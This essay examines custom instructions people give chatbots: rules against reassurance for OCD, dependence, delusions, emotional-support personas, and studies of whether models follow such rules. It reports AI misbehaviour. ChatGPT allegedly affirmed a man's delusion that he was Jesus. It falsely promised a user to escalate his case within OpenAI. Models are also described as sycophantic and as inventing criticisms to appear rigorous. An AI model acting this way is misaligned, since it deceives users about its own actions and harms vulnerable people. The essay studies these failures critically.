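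In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention (ERP), patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. Erik would touch the handle and not ask ChatGPT about it. In the theory Zaboski and colleagues use, ERP gives him a memory that competes with his fear rather than erasing it. In that memory, he expected a disaster, none came, and he could stand not knowing. Even a true answer from ChatGPT ends the uncertainty before he can learn this, so a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve Erik's problem, although it would solve much of the problem with flattery.

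Relatives who answer such questions also tend to make symptoms worse, but they get tired of answering. Zaboski and colleagues call this kind of resistance "therapeutic friction". It depends on how fast an answer comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits the fear, how hard it is to get and how often the person can get it. Chatbots give fast, confident, specific answers that are easy to get, and a person can ask them again and again. Saini and Bailen (2026), in *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy*, add that a friend's exasperation can prompt an anxious person to seek professional help. The analogy with human reassurance is a good argument, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure.

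### An instruction to withhold reassurance

Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, an article by a therapist for an American mental health provider, recommends telling a chatbot that you have OCD, much as a therapist might coach a patient's family. The therapist who wrote it had compulsively asked a chatbot through the night how to get a baby to sleep. The article suggests a standing instruction that gives the diagnosis and then says, "Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates." If the user asks for reassurance anyway, the chatbot should "gently redirect me toward ERP, uncertainty tolerance, or response prevention".

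The ban on probabilities goes against many LessWrong users' wish for the model to say how sure it is. That habit can make a chatbot more useful to most people but worse for Erik. If ChatGPT tells him that his risk is below one in a million, he may take the number as reassurance or start to worry that he is the one in a million.

The chatbot also has to recognise which questions seek reassurance. The therapist suggests that before typing, people ask themselves whether the question feels urgent, whether they are trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they are more distressed than curious. ChatGPT can't observe any of this directly. "Can HIV survive on metal?" might come from Erik or from a nursing student. The article also has prompts for single questions, such as a request to explain something "without reassuring me". With these, the user labels the question, so the chatbot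 doesn't have to guess. But Erik is least likely to add the label when he most needs it, which is the main reason to have a standing rule.

ChatGPT suggested the wording of the instruction, and the therapist passed it on, so the instruction is better evidence of what an OCD specialist considers suitable than of what people with OCD ask for on their own.

Other clinicians give similar advice. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026) presents a clinical psychologist's prompts for safer conversations. *AI reassurance and the mental health risk* (Chaedrol's Washington Horizon, 2026) summarizes an article in which Saini and Bailen suggest instructing the chatbot to withhold reassurance about particular worries and encourage the user to sit with the distress. Their patients report turning to the chatbot less once they know it won't give them relief. This is only an anecdote, but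 it suggests that much of a rule's benefit may come from making people less tempted to start a conversation. A chatbot that follows the rule inconsistently could undo that benefit, because people find it hard to give up a habit that is still occasionally rewarded.

### What people with OCD report

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit community for people with OCD. In 35 posts, AI was the subject of an obsession, such as a fear that a teacher would wrongly accuse the poster of using it. In 31, people acted on a compulsion by using AI to seek reassurance, confess or make decisions. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and found them by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT", so the numbers don't show how common these problems are among people with OCD.

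Many of the posters who sought reassurance knew they were doing it and used the clinical terms for it. One wanted to stop but kept asking ChatGPT "dumb stuff". Another now took questions to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and thought the friends believed the OCD had improved as a result. A third had used ChatGPT to decide what to study and, at 23, had asked it what to do in old age. People asked one another how to stop, and one post warned in capital letters against using ChatGPT for reassurance at all.

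None of the posts that Barkhuff quotes describes a standing rule against reassurance. One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions entirely, apparently without such a rule, while another reported that it had encouraged compulsions. A rule might at least make ChatGPT more predictable. But writing prompts can become part of the disorder. One poster spent a long time writing prompts to keep the AI from missing any detail, and still got stomach aches from worrying that it would. Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford's OCD clinic, told Crisis Now that chatbots may reinforce perfectionism as well as reassurance-seeking.

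### Dependence, delusions and practical support

Rules against flattery may not reduce dependence on a chatbot, although they can look like rules against it. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with anxiety and depression who began using ChatGPT at work in 2024. Over the next two years, she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, to interpret texts from romantic partners, and to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. She told her therapist, "I'm worried I'm becoming dependent on ChatGPT."

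Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. Then she kept asking it, "Are you just saying that?" ChatGPT sometimes began by warning her that its answer would be hard to read, and she found those answers more believable. The instruction seems to have made ChatGPT's reassurance more convincing. This is a single case based on clinical observation, so it can't show that the instruction made her worse, but she also needed a rule about how often to ask.

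Zaboski and colleagues propose limits of that kind. A patient might start by asking only one question about a worry, without following up or rewording it to get a more certain answer, and later make small decisions before consulting the chatbot. These rules are for the patient to follow, though some could go into a settings field. Karr suggests steps that don't involve the chatbot, such as going for a walk without a phone, or setting a timer for five minutes before seeking reassurance and gradually lengthening the delay.

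A timer is probably also better than a written rule for limiting long sessions. *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025) reports that some users with OCD question ChatGPT for hours. A user could tell it to end the conversation after half an hour, but the Sheppard Pratt therapist warns that AI "can't tell time very well".

Limits on use may also fail to reduce the underlying anxiety. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds more widely, some heavy use is a symptom of anxiety or depression.

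A rule against reinforcing delusions has to work when its author may no longer think it applies. In an invented example, someone who has had a manic episode writes, "If I tell you I have a special mission, don't agree. Tell me to call my sister." A pending lawsuit in California concerns a man who gave ChatGPT a similar warning. Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* reports that he told it he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. The lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o then affirmed that he was Jesus and eventually spoke to him as God.

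*Technological folie à deux* describes how this could happen. A chatbot validates a belief, the user becomes more convinced and says so, and the chatbot's next replies build on what the user has said. A warning is then a few lines in a growing text that supports the belief. That text can become very long. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words from the delusional episode of Allan Brooks, a user whom ChatGPT had convinced that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation within OpenAI. Users therefore can't rely on ChatGPT's own answer about whether it will enforce a rule. Brooks's case was extreme, but Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis that found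 chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs.

In other wellbeing rules, people ask the chatbot for help instead of restraint. The Sheppard Pratt therapist suggests having it remind you, whenever a difficult topic comes up, to acknowledge the emotion, ground yourself in your body and return to what you were doing. Someone with ADHD who struggles to start tasks might write, "Give me one small step and wait until I've done it." An autistic user might ask for a plain explanation of what an ambiguous message probably means. The ADHD and autism examples are also invented, and the second resembles something Hailey did when she was anxious. Whether asking for such explanations is harmful probably depends on whether one is enough.

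### Chatbots built for emotional support

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for their own emotional support from scratch. The researchers used social media in mainland China to recruit adults who were struggling emotionally and were moderately or very lonely, excluding those who reported severe mental health conditions. For seven to ten days, participants used a website called ChatLab to describe themselves, write a chatbot's persona, choose its voice and picture, and talk to it. The analysis covers 22 people aged 21 to 40, 14 of whom had little or no experience with language models. They created 118 personas, from one to 13 each.

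| Purpose | Example of a persona |
|---|---|
| Comfort | A little dog called Lele, "patient" and "healing" |
| Confronting a source of stress | "a cunning advisor who doesn't understand students" |
| Intellectual discussion | The philosopher Martin Heidegger, but "humorous" and "gentle" |
| Self-discovery | "my shadow, who believes that silence can resolve 70% of issues" |
| Therapeutic support | A relationship counsellor who gives comfort and practical advice after a breakup |

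Not all of these lonely people asked for warmth. The person who wrote the shadow told it there was "No need to say comforting words". Another participant wanted a chatbot to speak freely because "I just want to hear the truth." One student wrote a wizard who would stay by her side every day and teach a lesson to anyone who upset her. She later appreciated a gentler side of the chatbot.

Most participants changed personas as their problems changed. One graduate student had the chatbot play a PhD supervisor when worried about work, and an affectionate little daughter when lonely. Three people mostly kept one persona and gradually added to it. Zheng and colleagues had asked participants to customise a chatbot every day, sent them reminders and shown them sample prompts, so people might have switched personas less often without this prompting. After using ChatLab, some participants wanted charts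 of their moods and topics to see how the conversations were affecting them. The study didn't measure effects on wellbeing.

Some personas didn't behave as written. The chatbot was too calm to make a convincing bully, and role-players similarly complain about characters who won't stay hostile. The student who wrote the wizard had grown up in a family that favoured sons. She also wrote a mother who adored her son and neglected her daughters, then played the son, but the chatbot's mother treated all her children fairly. The student said this failed to meet her emotional need but did "something more significant", because it showed her another kind of family.

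Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should bring up painful subjects again. One didn't want it to mention a topic they had vented about in the previous conversation. Another wanted it to remember everything, because real relationships aren't entirely positive. A third wanted to block some memories temporarily and restore them later. A temporary block has an advantage over a permanent ban, because someone's tolerance for an upsetting subject may change. For a person with OCD, a permanent ban could be harmful. If Erik forbade any mention of HIV, the chatbot would be helping him avoid what he is meant to face in ERP.

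### Binding a later self

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order ones, like Carla's wish not to want long explanations late at night. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but also wants not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he satisfies the craving but acts against his second-order desire. A writer with OCD describes a similar conflict in Prospect. The writer knew that seeking reassurance online was a destructive compulsion, but repeatedly turned to ChatGPT because the help felt nice, and later concluded, "I lied to myself".

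A rule against reassurance lets someone choose between such desires in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Psychiatrists use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which a patient, while well, authorises treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it then. Erik's rule has the same structure, because he writes it on a calm afternoon to apply when he is frightened at midnight.

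But Erik's rule is a weak contract by the standard of the myth, because he has no crew to enforce it. OpenAI lets him edit or delete his instructions at any time, and Zaboski and colleagues note that a distressed patient can open a session without them. He could also ask a search engine, a forum or his sister. Even if he leaves the rule in place, ChatGPT may break it if he pleads, and under OpenAI's chain of command his latest message normally takes priority over his settings.

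The rule might still help a little. Deleting it takes about a minute, and Karr's timer starts at only five minutes. Erik would also have to notice that he was deleting the rule, which would make it harder to tell himself he was only curious. Zaboski and colleagues nevertheless treat instructions to the chatbot as an addition to behavioural treatment, partly because models follow them imperfectly and settings vary between products. They haven't tested any of their treatment suggestions.

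Following the rule can also be a mistake. A general ban on reassurance could steer someone with a new and serious symptom towards tolerating uncertainty when they should see a doctor. A patient may start compulsively checking that the reassurance blocker works. Zaboski and colleagues also warn against blocking help with emails, translation or starting tasks along with reassurance. They recommend that clinicians distinguish unwanted thoughts of harm from suicidal thoughts, a distinction that a chatbot told not to comfort anyone might miss.

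Another objection is philosophical. Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have more authority than a first-order one. Erik's calm judgement seems better because he understands his disorder when calm and has seen where the questions lead. Another person might forbid comfort because they feel they don't deserve any. The Sheppard Pratt therapist notes that people with OCD sometimes use exposure exercises to punish themselves and that AI can't reliably detect this. For such a person, "Never comfort me" would be both a second-order preference and a symptom. Erik's knowledge of his disorder is the main support for his rule, and a therapist's agreement adds to it.

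### Users who want more comfort

Some people ask for more validation and say it helps. The student with the wizard wanted unconditional care, and some Reddit users valued this in ChatGPT. Even among Barkhuff's posters, one said that reassurance from AI always ended an OCD spiral, and expected downvotes for saying so. In interviews for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24 adults with OCD valued empathy and reassurance from clinicians, though they doubted that AI could replace them.

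Not all reassurance-seeking is compulsive. Karr says that everyone needs reassurance once in a while, and that it can foster connection and help people move on. The reasons for Erik's rule don't apply to a lonely person who wants a kind word after a bad day, and refusing that person might only make the day worse.

But a report that reassurance helped doesn't show whether it was good for the person, because immediate relief also keeps a compulsion going. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* argues that easier relief may teach people to tolerate less discomfort, so that they need relief more often. Knowing what happened next would be more useful. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how a person knew when to stop. Someone using a chatbot as a tool stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The poster whose spiral always ends may be doing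 well, unless the same question is back the next morning.

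## Do chatbots follow the rules, and do the rules help?

Dana's rule, "Don't praise my ideas", could fail in three ways. ChatGPT might ignore it and call her next business plan brilliant. It might leave out the praise but still approve a plan that will lose money. Or it might invent a flaw in a good plan, leaving her worse off than she would be without the rule. Researchers have mostly studied whether models obey the wording of a rule, because software can often check that. They know less about whether rules change the behaviour the user wanted to change, and less still about whether the user benefits.

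### Many rules at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with one to 12 constraints. One task was an essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" and with no word longer than eight letters. With one constraint, the models succeeded 71% of the time. With eight, they met a given constraint about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

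Most custom instructions are easier than this, and newer models may do better. But Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of obeying every rule is roughly the product of the chances of obeying each one. The table shows how often a reply would obey every rule if failures were fully independent and every rule applied to every reply.

| How often the model follows each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
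|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a chatbot followed each of a user's 20 rules 95% of the time, the user would see at least one broken rule in nearly two out of three replies. The user might well conclude that the chatbot ignores instructions, although it follows almost all of them.

Chatbots break some kinds of rules more than others. In Vasileva's tests, each added constraint reduced compliance with constraints on a text's structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with those on individual words. *Instruction Capacity*, a literature review by Kutomanov (2026), describes another experiment, in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a second problem. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. That is some evidence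 against the theory, popular with role-players and some Reddit users, that prohibitions backfire. However, the experiment used prohibitions that software could check, and the result may not hold for much vaguer ones such as "don't be sycophantic".

Asking the model to try harder doesn't help much. When Vasileva had models plan before writing, the results didn't improve, and having them correct their answers afterwards let them handle only one or two more constraints. The Belgian LessWrong user's "ghghgh" shortcut, which tells Claude to reread the rules and try again, relies on the same kind of correction.

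Neat formatting doesn't make chatbots follow a long list of rules reliably either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules in various formats, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Once a list reached 80 rules, according to Kutomanov, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, regardless of format or placement. ChatGPT's larger limit of 5,000 characters for subscribers may therefore lead them to write more rules than it can reliably follow.

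### Long conversations

A custom instruction stays at the start of the text while the conversation after it grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and other work in which they eventually returned to their defaults. One proposed explanation is that the model gives the instruction less weight as the conversation gets longer.

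The SEQUOR benchmark tests whether chatbots keep following constraints over 50 turns, using constraints from real conversations about style, format, length and similar matters. Kutomanov reports that compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when several applied at once. When the user replaced a constraint halfway through, compliance recovered but then fell faster than before. An AI model judged whether the replies complied, and AI judges can overstate compliance. In a different test with ten instructions, an AI judge rated compliance at 65.7%, while a software check measured it at 21.3%.

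Repeating the rules helps models follow them. In an earlier test with conversations about pictures, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points. SillyTavern's post-history instructions take the same approach, since they come after the conversation so far. An ordinary ChatGPT user can get a similar effect by restating the rule or starting a new chat. The problem may come partly from training. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that steers a model towards an instruction at every word it writes. Its effect still weakened over ten turns, though less so after training on longer texts.

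### Preferences the chatbot has to remember

Chatbots increasingly try to work out preferences that nobody has written down. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for this. It simulates four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user has preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as how much it explains and when it asks before acting, and some of these preferences differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions representing four months, the users react to what the assistant does but never state a preference outright.

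Without any memory, the assistants chose the setting the user wanted 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for guessing. Three memory systems that searched past sessions for relevant passages did no better. They found what the user and assistant had done, but rarely how the user had wanted it done. With a fourth system, which kept notes that the assistant read in full each time, the assistants chose the right setting 59.2% of the time.

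Those notes resemble custom instructions because they are always in the prompt, and they caused a similar problem. One user asked for one task at a time in a personal session, and the assistant later took the same approach at work, where the user wanted it to organise several tasks together. When a user's work and personal preferences differed, the assistants with notes applied the same preference to both 27% of the time.

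Li and colleagues also tested the closest match to a written rule by telling the assistants the right preference outright. The assistants then almost always selected the correct setting, but they didn't always act on it. For the five hardest settings, which included terse replies, hidden reasoning and few alternatives, the share of replies that followed the preference well rose from 24% to 59%. One assistant selected the setting for hidden reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Asking for brevity therefore helps a lot but still often fails, at least in this simulation, where another AI model graded the replies.

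### The em dash

The ban on em dashes is the best-known rule that ChatGPT couldn't follow. The model used so many that readers began to treat them as a sign of AI writing, and users spent years telling it to stop. Many were as frustrated as the Belgian user, who banned em dashes several times in capital letters.

Avoiding em dashes is harder than avoiding opening compliments because a reply has only one opening but may have many places for a dash. If ChatGPT avoided 95% of its usual dashes, a reply with ten places for them would still contain at least one about 40% of the time. One is enough to annoy somebody who wanted none, or to look out of place in an email.

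In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would finally obey a custom instruction not to use em dashes. The default stayed the same for users without that instruction. OpenAI in effect treated the dash as a matter of taste, like Ben's preference for lists, but many of the people who had banned it probably saw it as a fault, as Ana sees padding. Anyone who wants to avoid dashes also has to keep the rule in their settings.

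### Instructions against flattery

A chatbot fully follows a rule against em dashes once it stops using them, but most people who write a rule against flattery want the chatbot to judge their claims properly as well as stop saying "Great question!"

Instructions can achieve some of this. Naveed and Fain's fairly detailed prompt for an objective assistant raised the share of right answers by 22 percentage points.

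The effect was smaller in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), which tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on questions derived from online searches. The researchers had a user express a wrong belief, then compared the models' answers with and without an instruction against sycophancy. The instruction reduced the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points, and in some settings it didn't help. When DeepSeek and Doubao answered without first reasoning through the problem, the instruction also made them uncertain on about 21% of the questions they had answered correctly despite the user's belief. A user might mistake this hedging for honesty.

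Press reports in October 2026 described a more impressive result. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), citing the news site Tech Xplore, describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. A French article published two days later, *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026), probably covers the same work. The figure is a relative reduction, so a chatbot that had endorsed delusions in 40 of 100 replies would still do so in about ten, which may be too many for someone in a delusional episode. Simulated users also can't show how real people would respond to being contradicted.

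The timing of the instruction may matter too. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk to simulated users with delusional beliefs and, on the fourth turn, told the models to "be honest". The models objected to the user's claims, then went back to affirming them within a few turns. They correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra's untested explanation is that a model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies, and one correction can't outweigh a long record of agreement. If so, a standing rule has an advantage over a complaint in the middle of a chat, because it applies before the model first agrees. The samples were small, and most of the interventions were tested on only one model.

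Wording also matters. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content written as a question and as several kinds of statement. The models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote "I believe". Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Dana might therefore do better with "Treat my plans as questions about whether they would work" than with a ban on praise. Few of the rules people share online are like this. Most name the fault without saying how to avoid it.

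### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. Usama and Chang measured how much different system prompts change those numbers in *The System Prompt Illusion* (September 2026). They ran 17 open models on the same 100 queries, with and without each of 20 prompts, and counted a layer as changed if a standard measure of similarity fell below 0.95.

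Prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average. Formatting instructions changed 45% and restrictions to one subject 26%. Safety instructions changed only 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 5% for nearly empty prompts. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer, with an average accuracy of 98%. The model had evidently encoded the safety instructions, even though they changed little of its processing.

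To check that the changed layers mattered, Usama and Chang replaced the numbers in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than doing the same to the five least affected layers.

Usama and Chang's study fits the common experience that a rule can easily change a chatbot's voice, but it doesn't show that models act out a personality deeply and obey restrictions only superficially, or that rules about judgement fail. The queries were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, so an instruction to refuse harmful requests rarely applied, while an instruction to be a Shakespearean actor affects every sentence. "Correct me when I'm wrong", which they didn't test, would also make little difference in a conversation where the user was right. Even when a restriction does apply, a small change in the model's activity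 can be enough to follow it, since refusing a request may depend on only a few features of that activity.

### A performance of rigour

Some people in the LessWrong thread thought such rules changed only the chatbot's voice. One commenter, who admitted to having experimented little, said system prompts are good at adjusting tone and format. But in this commenter's experience, asking for probabilities or for criticism of one's ideas doesn't make the model smarter or less sycophantic. Instead, the model forces signs of objectivity into its answers, which the commenter called a "painfully apparent LARP" (live-action role-play).

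Another user started using a system prompt after reading the thread and, about a week later, planned to remove it. It seemed to have no effect on ChatGPT, while Claude applied it much too strictly and added obviously wrong criticisms after true statements. When the user asked for the biblical story of Balaam, Claude told it and then noted that the talking donkey "tests credulity from a rationalist perspective", but did not question God, the angels, the prophecies or the curses.

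Claude's reply is what one would expect if a model has learned what critical writing looks like and the story contains no claim that needs criticism. A rule like "always challenge my assumptions" requires a challenge in every reply, even when the user's assumptions are fine. The New Zealander's rule, "Push back if I'm likely wrong", applies only when the user is likely wrong. The model still has to judge when that is, and bad judgement about this is what makes flattery harmful.

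The user with about 25,000 words of instructions, including Claude's own notes, had given up on rules against flattery. Every version this user tried also gave Claude an "edgy" persona, and Claude then seemed to write worse code and estimate probabilities less accurately. This is only one person's impression, but a chatbot that sounds blunt may sometimes be playing a character.

A rule can also cause problems that the user doesn't trace back to it. Gwern Branwen describes a blogger who complained that Claude couldn't manage even simple copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt that made Claude say almost nothing. The blogger had written it for ChatGPT, or at least used it there, before pasting it into Claude. Anyone who read the complaint would have blamed Claude's default behaviour.

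Plenty of users report that their rules help. One LessWrong member wrote that a long prompt worked "pretty well" and had helped a few friends. Another told Claude which phrases it had overused, such as "the key insight", and found that this also reduced similar habits the rule didn't mention. A third preferred their own ChatGPT's answers to those their friends got, but "mostly on vibes". Branwen tested several new prompts by asking for short stories and concluded that they "don't not seem to work", but wished for a better way to test them.

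Asking the chatbot for its opinion is not a better way to judge the rules. One user had Claude criticise their custom instructions repeatedly until it had no more objections. Claude then called the section on sycophancy and bluntness "excellent", and the user couldn't decide whether that was a good sign.

### Whether the user is better off

Controlled evidence on whether instructions help comes from experiments in which researchers, not users, wrote them. In one by Braden Hall and William Hart, which Lee describes in the Korean article, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People who talked to the affirming chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had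 learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth. The unmodified chatbot had about the same effect as the affirming one on both enjoyment and depth of thought.

A rule that made the default more challenging might therefore get Dana to think harder and enjoy the conversation somewhat less. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and those who are contradicted may write more simply to defend themselves. Bo and colleagues measured performance directly, and their novices did far better with the corrective chatbot than with one that confirmed people's misconceptions. This comparison doesn't show how much a rule would improve on an ordinary default.

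The benefit also depends on the task. Someone who bans em dashes to make their emails look natural benefits as soon as the dashes disappear, but someone who asks for criticism to make better decisions benefits only if the criticism is right and they act on it.

### Why a rule stays in the settings

People sometimes keep rules that don't work. One of Wan and colleagues' interviewees thought a prompt that performs poorly wasn't worth saving, but users who banned em dashes kept the ban, repeated it and put it in capitals because it didn't work. Their persistence showed an unmet wish that counting only successful rules would have missed.

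People keep other rules out of habit. The blogger carried an old ChatGPT prompt over to another company's model, and no one reading the prompt could have told that the blogger now wanted something different.

Users can also keep a rule because they believe it works, whether or not it does. This belief is hard to correct because they see only the replies written with the rule in place. They can credit the rule for a good reply and suppose that a bad one might have been worse without it. A ban on dashes is easier to check because anyone can see a dash. Users can't check "be objective" this way, and they can mistake a confident tone or an invented criticism for objectivity.

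The best clues are therefore outside the text, such as when the author last edited the rule and what happens when they switch it off. A user could ask a friend to remove the rule on some days, then try to guess which days those were. One LessWrong member had built up a long prompt, mostly in response to particular errors, but admitted never having compared the chatbot's answers with and without it.

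## Do these rules reflect what the wider public wants?

There is no public figure for how many people have written custom instructions, though every ChatGPT plan includes the feature, according to OpenAI's help page. Clark and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had paid little attention to how people use the feature.

The nearest evidence concerns ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 additions to these notes and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user. ChatGPT made the rest without being told to. This suggests that people seldom tell ChatGPT what to remember, but the figure is a share of notes, not of people, and someone with careful custom instructions might never need to give such a command. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development,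 17 of 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could personalise its answers, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. If that is typical of people who write software with AI, many other users have probably never looked at the settings.

### The people who don't appear

Satisfied users have little reason to write rules, and no reason to complain on Reddit that a chatbot broke one. Some dissatisfied users don't write rules either, because they don't know they can or because they find it easier to rephrase a question than to open a menu. Other people keep their rules private, and these may differ from the rules people post, since a clever prompt is more interesting to other users than a request to be gentle about a divorce.

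The public collections also leave out most people who don't use English, since the Reddit collections and the LessWrong thread are all in English. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's user base has become "more global and more diverse", according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI talked to users in 22 countries before it launched custom instructions, so it may know how users' wishes differ between countries, but the public collections can't show this.

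Users who write no rules can greatly change the overall share who want a given behavior. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them write rules, and 40 of those 100 ask for bluntness. The share of all users who want bluntness could then be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 900 who wrote no rules want it, to 94%, if all of them do.

| Share of the 900 who want bluntness | Share of all 1,000 users who want it |
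|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 100% | 94% |

Concluding from the rules that 40% of users want bluntness assumes the middle row, in which people who write rules want bluntness as often as people who don't. Collecting more rules would only measure the share among rule-writers more precisely. Since people often write rules about things that annoy them, the rows above the middle seem likelier than those below it, but that is a guess, because nobody has asked the other 900 people. Even the 94% figure assumes that the 60 rule-writers who didn't mention bluntness don't want it.

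The public also includes people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey from that February. If only half of adults use the invented chatbot, the share of adults known to want bluntness falls to 2%, and the largest share that could want it rises to 97%.

### What 1,500 people wrote when asked

Narrowing this range requires asking people who haven't volunteered a rule. In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to imagine they were instructing an AI model and to write two to five sentences about the traits it should always show and the behaviour they didn't want (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Their answers resemble custom instructions, except that everyone had to write them, including the 16% who had never knowingly used a language model.

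The most common adjective was "factual", which appeared 221 times. "Accurate" appeared 113 times, "human" 106, "friendly" 99, "clear" 93, "creative" and "harmful" 89 each, "polite" 79, "helpful" 75, "respectful" 66 and "unbiased" 58. These are counts of words, not people, and they combine requests for a quality with requests to avoid it. One participant used "human" to say that the AI shouldn't pretend to be human, and another used "creative" to forbid creativity except on request.

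Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the same texts and coded what each person wanted.

| Behaviour | People who asked for it | People who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 (49%) | 0 |
| Friendliness, kindness or support | 348 (23%) | 6 |
| Practical usefulness | 334 (22%) | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 |
| Protecting people from danger | 319 (21%) | 0 |
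| Being easy to understand, or open about sources and methods | 291 (19%) | 1 |
| Careful thinking, such as admitting doubt | 276 (18%) | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 (9%) | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 (7%) | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions, or being biased | 12 (1%) | 265 |

Two human coders agreed only moderately on a sample of the texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the large gap between truthfulness and everything else is probably real. People meant different things by truth, however. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness had suppressed. The third group might consider a chatbot censored even if it satisfied the first.

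Half the participants didn't mention truth, but they weren't necessarily indifferent to it. The survey also asked everyone to rate the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, and being factual and informative averaged 89. In a short free-text answer, people write whatever comes to mind first. Many custom instructions must be written the same way, so someone whose only rule is "no emojis" presumably also wants correct answers.

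Participants disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values or cultural perspective. The average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The ratings roughly followed a bell curve, so about two-thirds fell between 28 and 80, from mild opposition to strong support. Participants also contradicted one another in a box where they could add other wishes. Some wanted the AI to sound more human, while others wanted it to admit to being a machine. One wanted it to be sensitive to indigenous views, and another wanted Western cultural norms.

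PRISM's participants were more varied than the users of a forum, but they don't represent the world's population. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and only 60 of the 1,500 were born in Asia. The British and American samples, about 300 people each, roughly matched the census for age, sex and ethnicity.

People's backgrounds made some difference to what they wrote. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for friendliness or support, and that people with graduate or professional degrees were 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. If the pattern holds, a forum made up mostly of men with advanced degrees would ask for these qualities less often than the public does, even if its members were typical of men with such degrees.

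### Two years later

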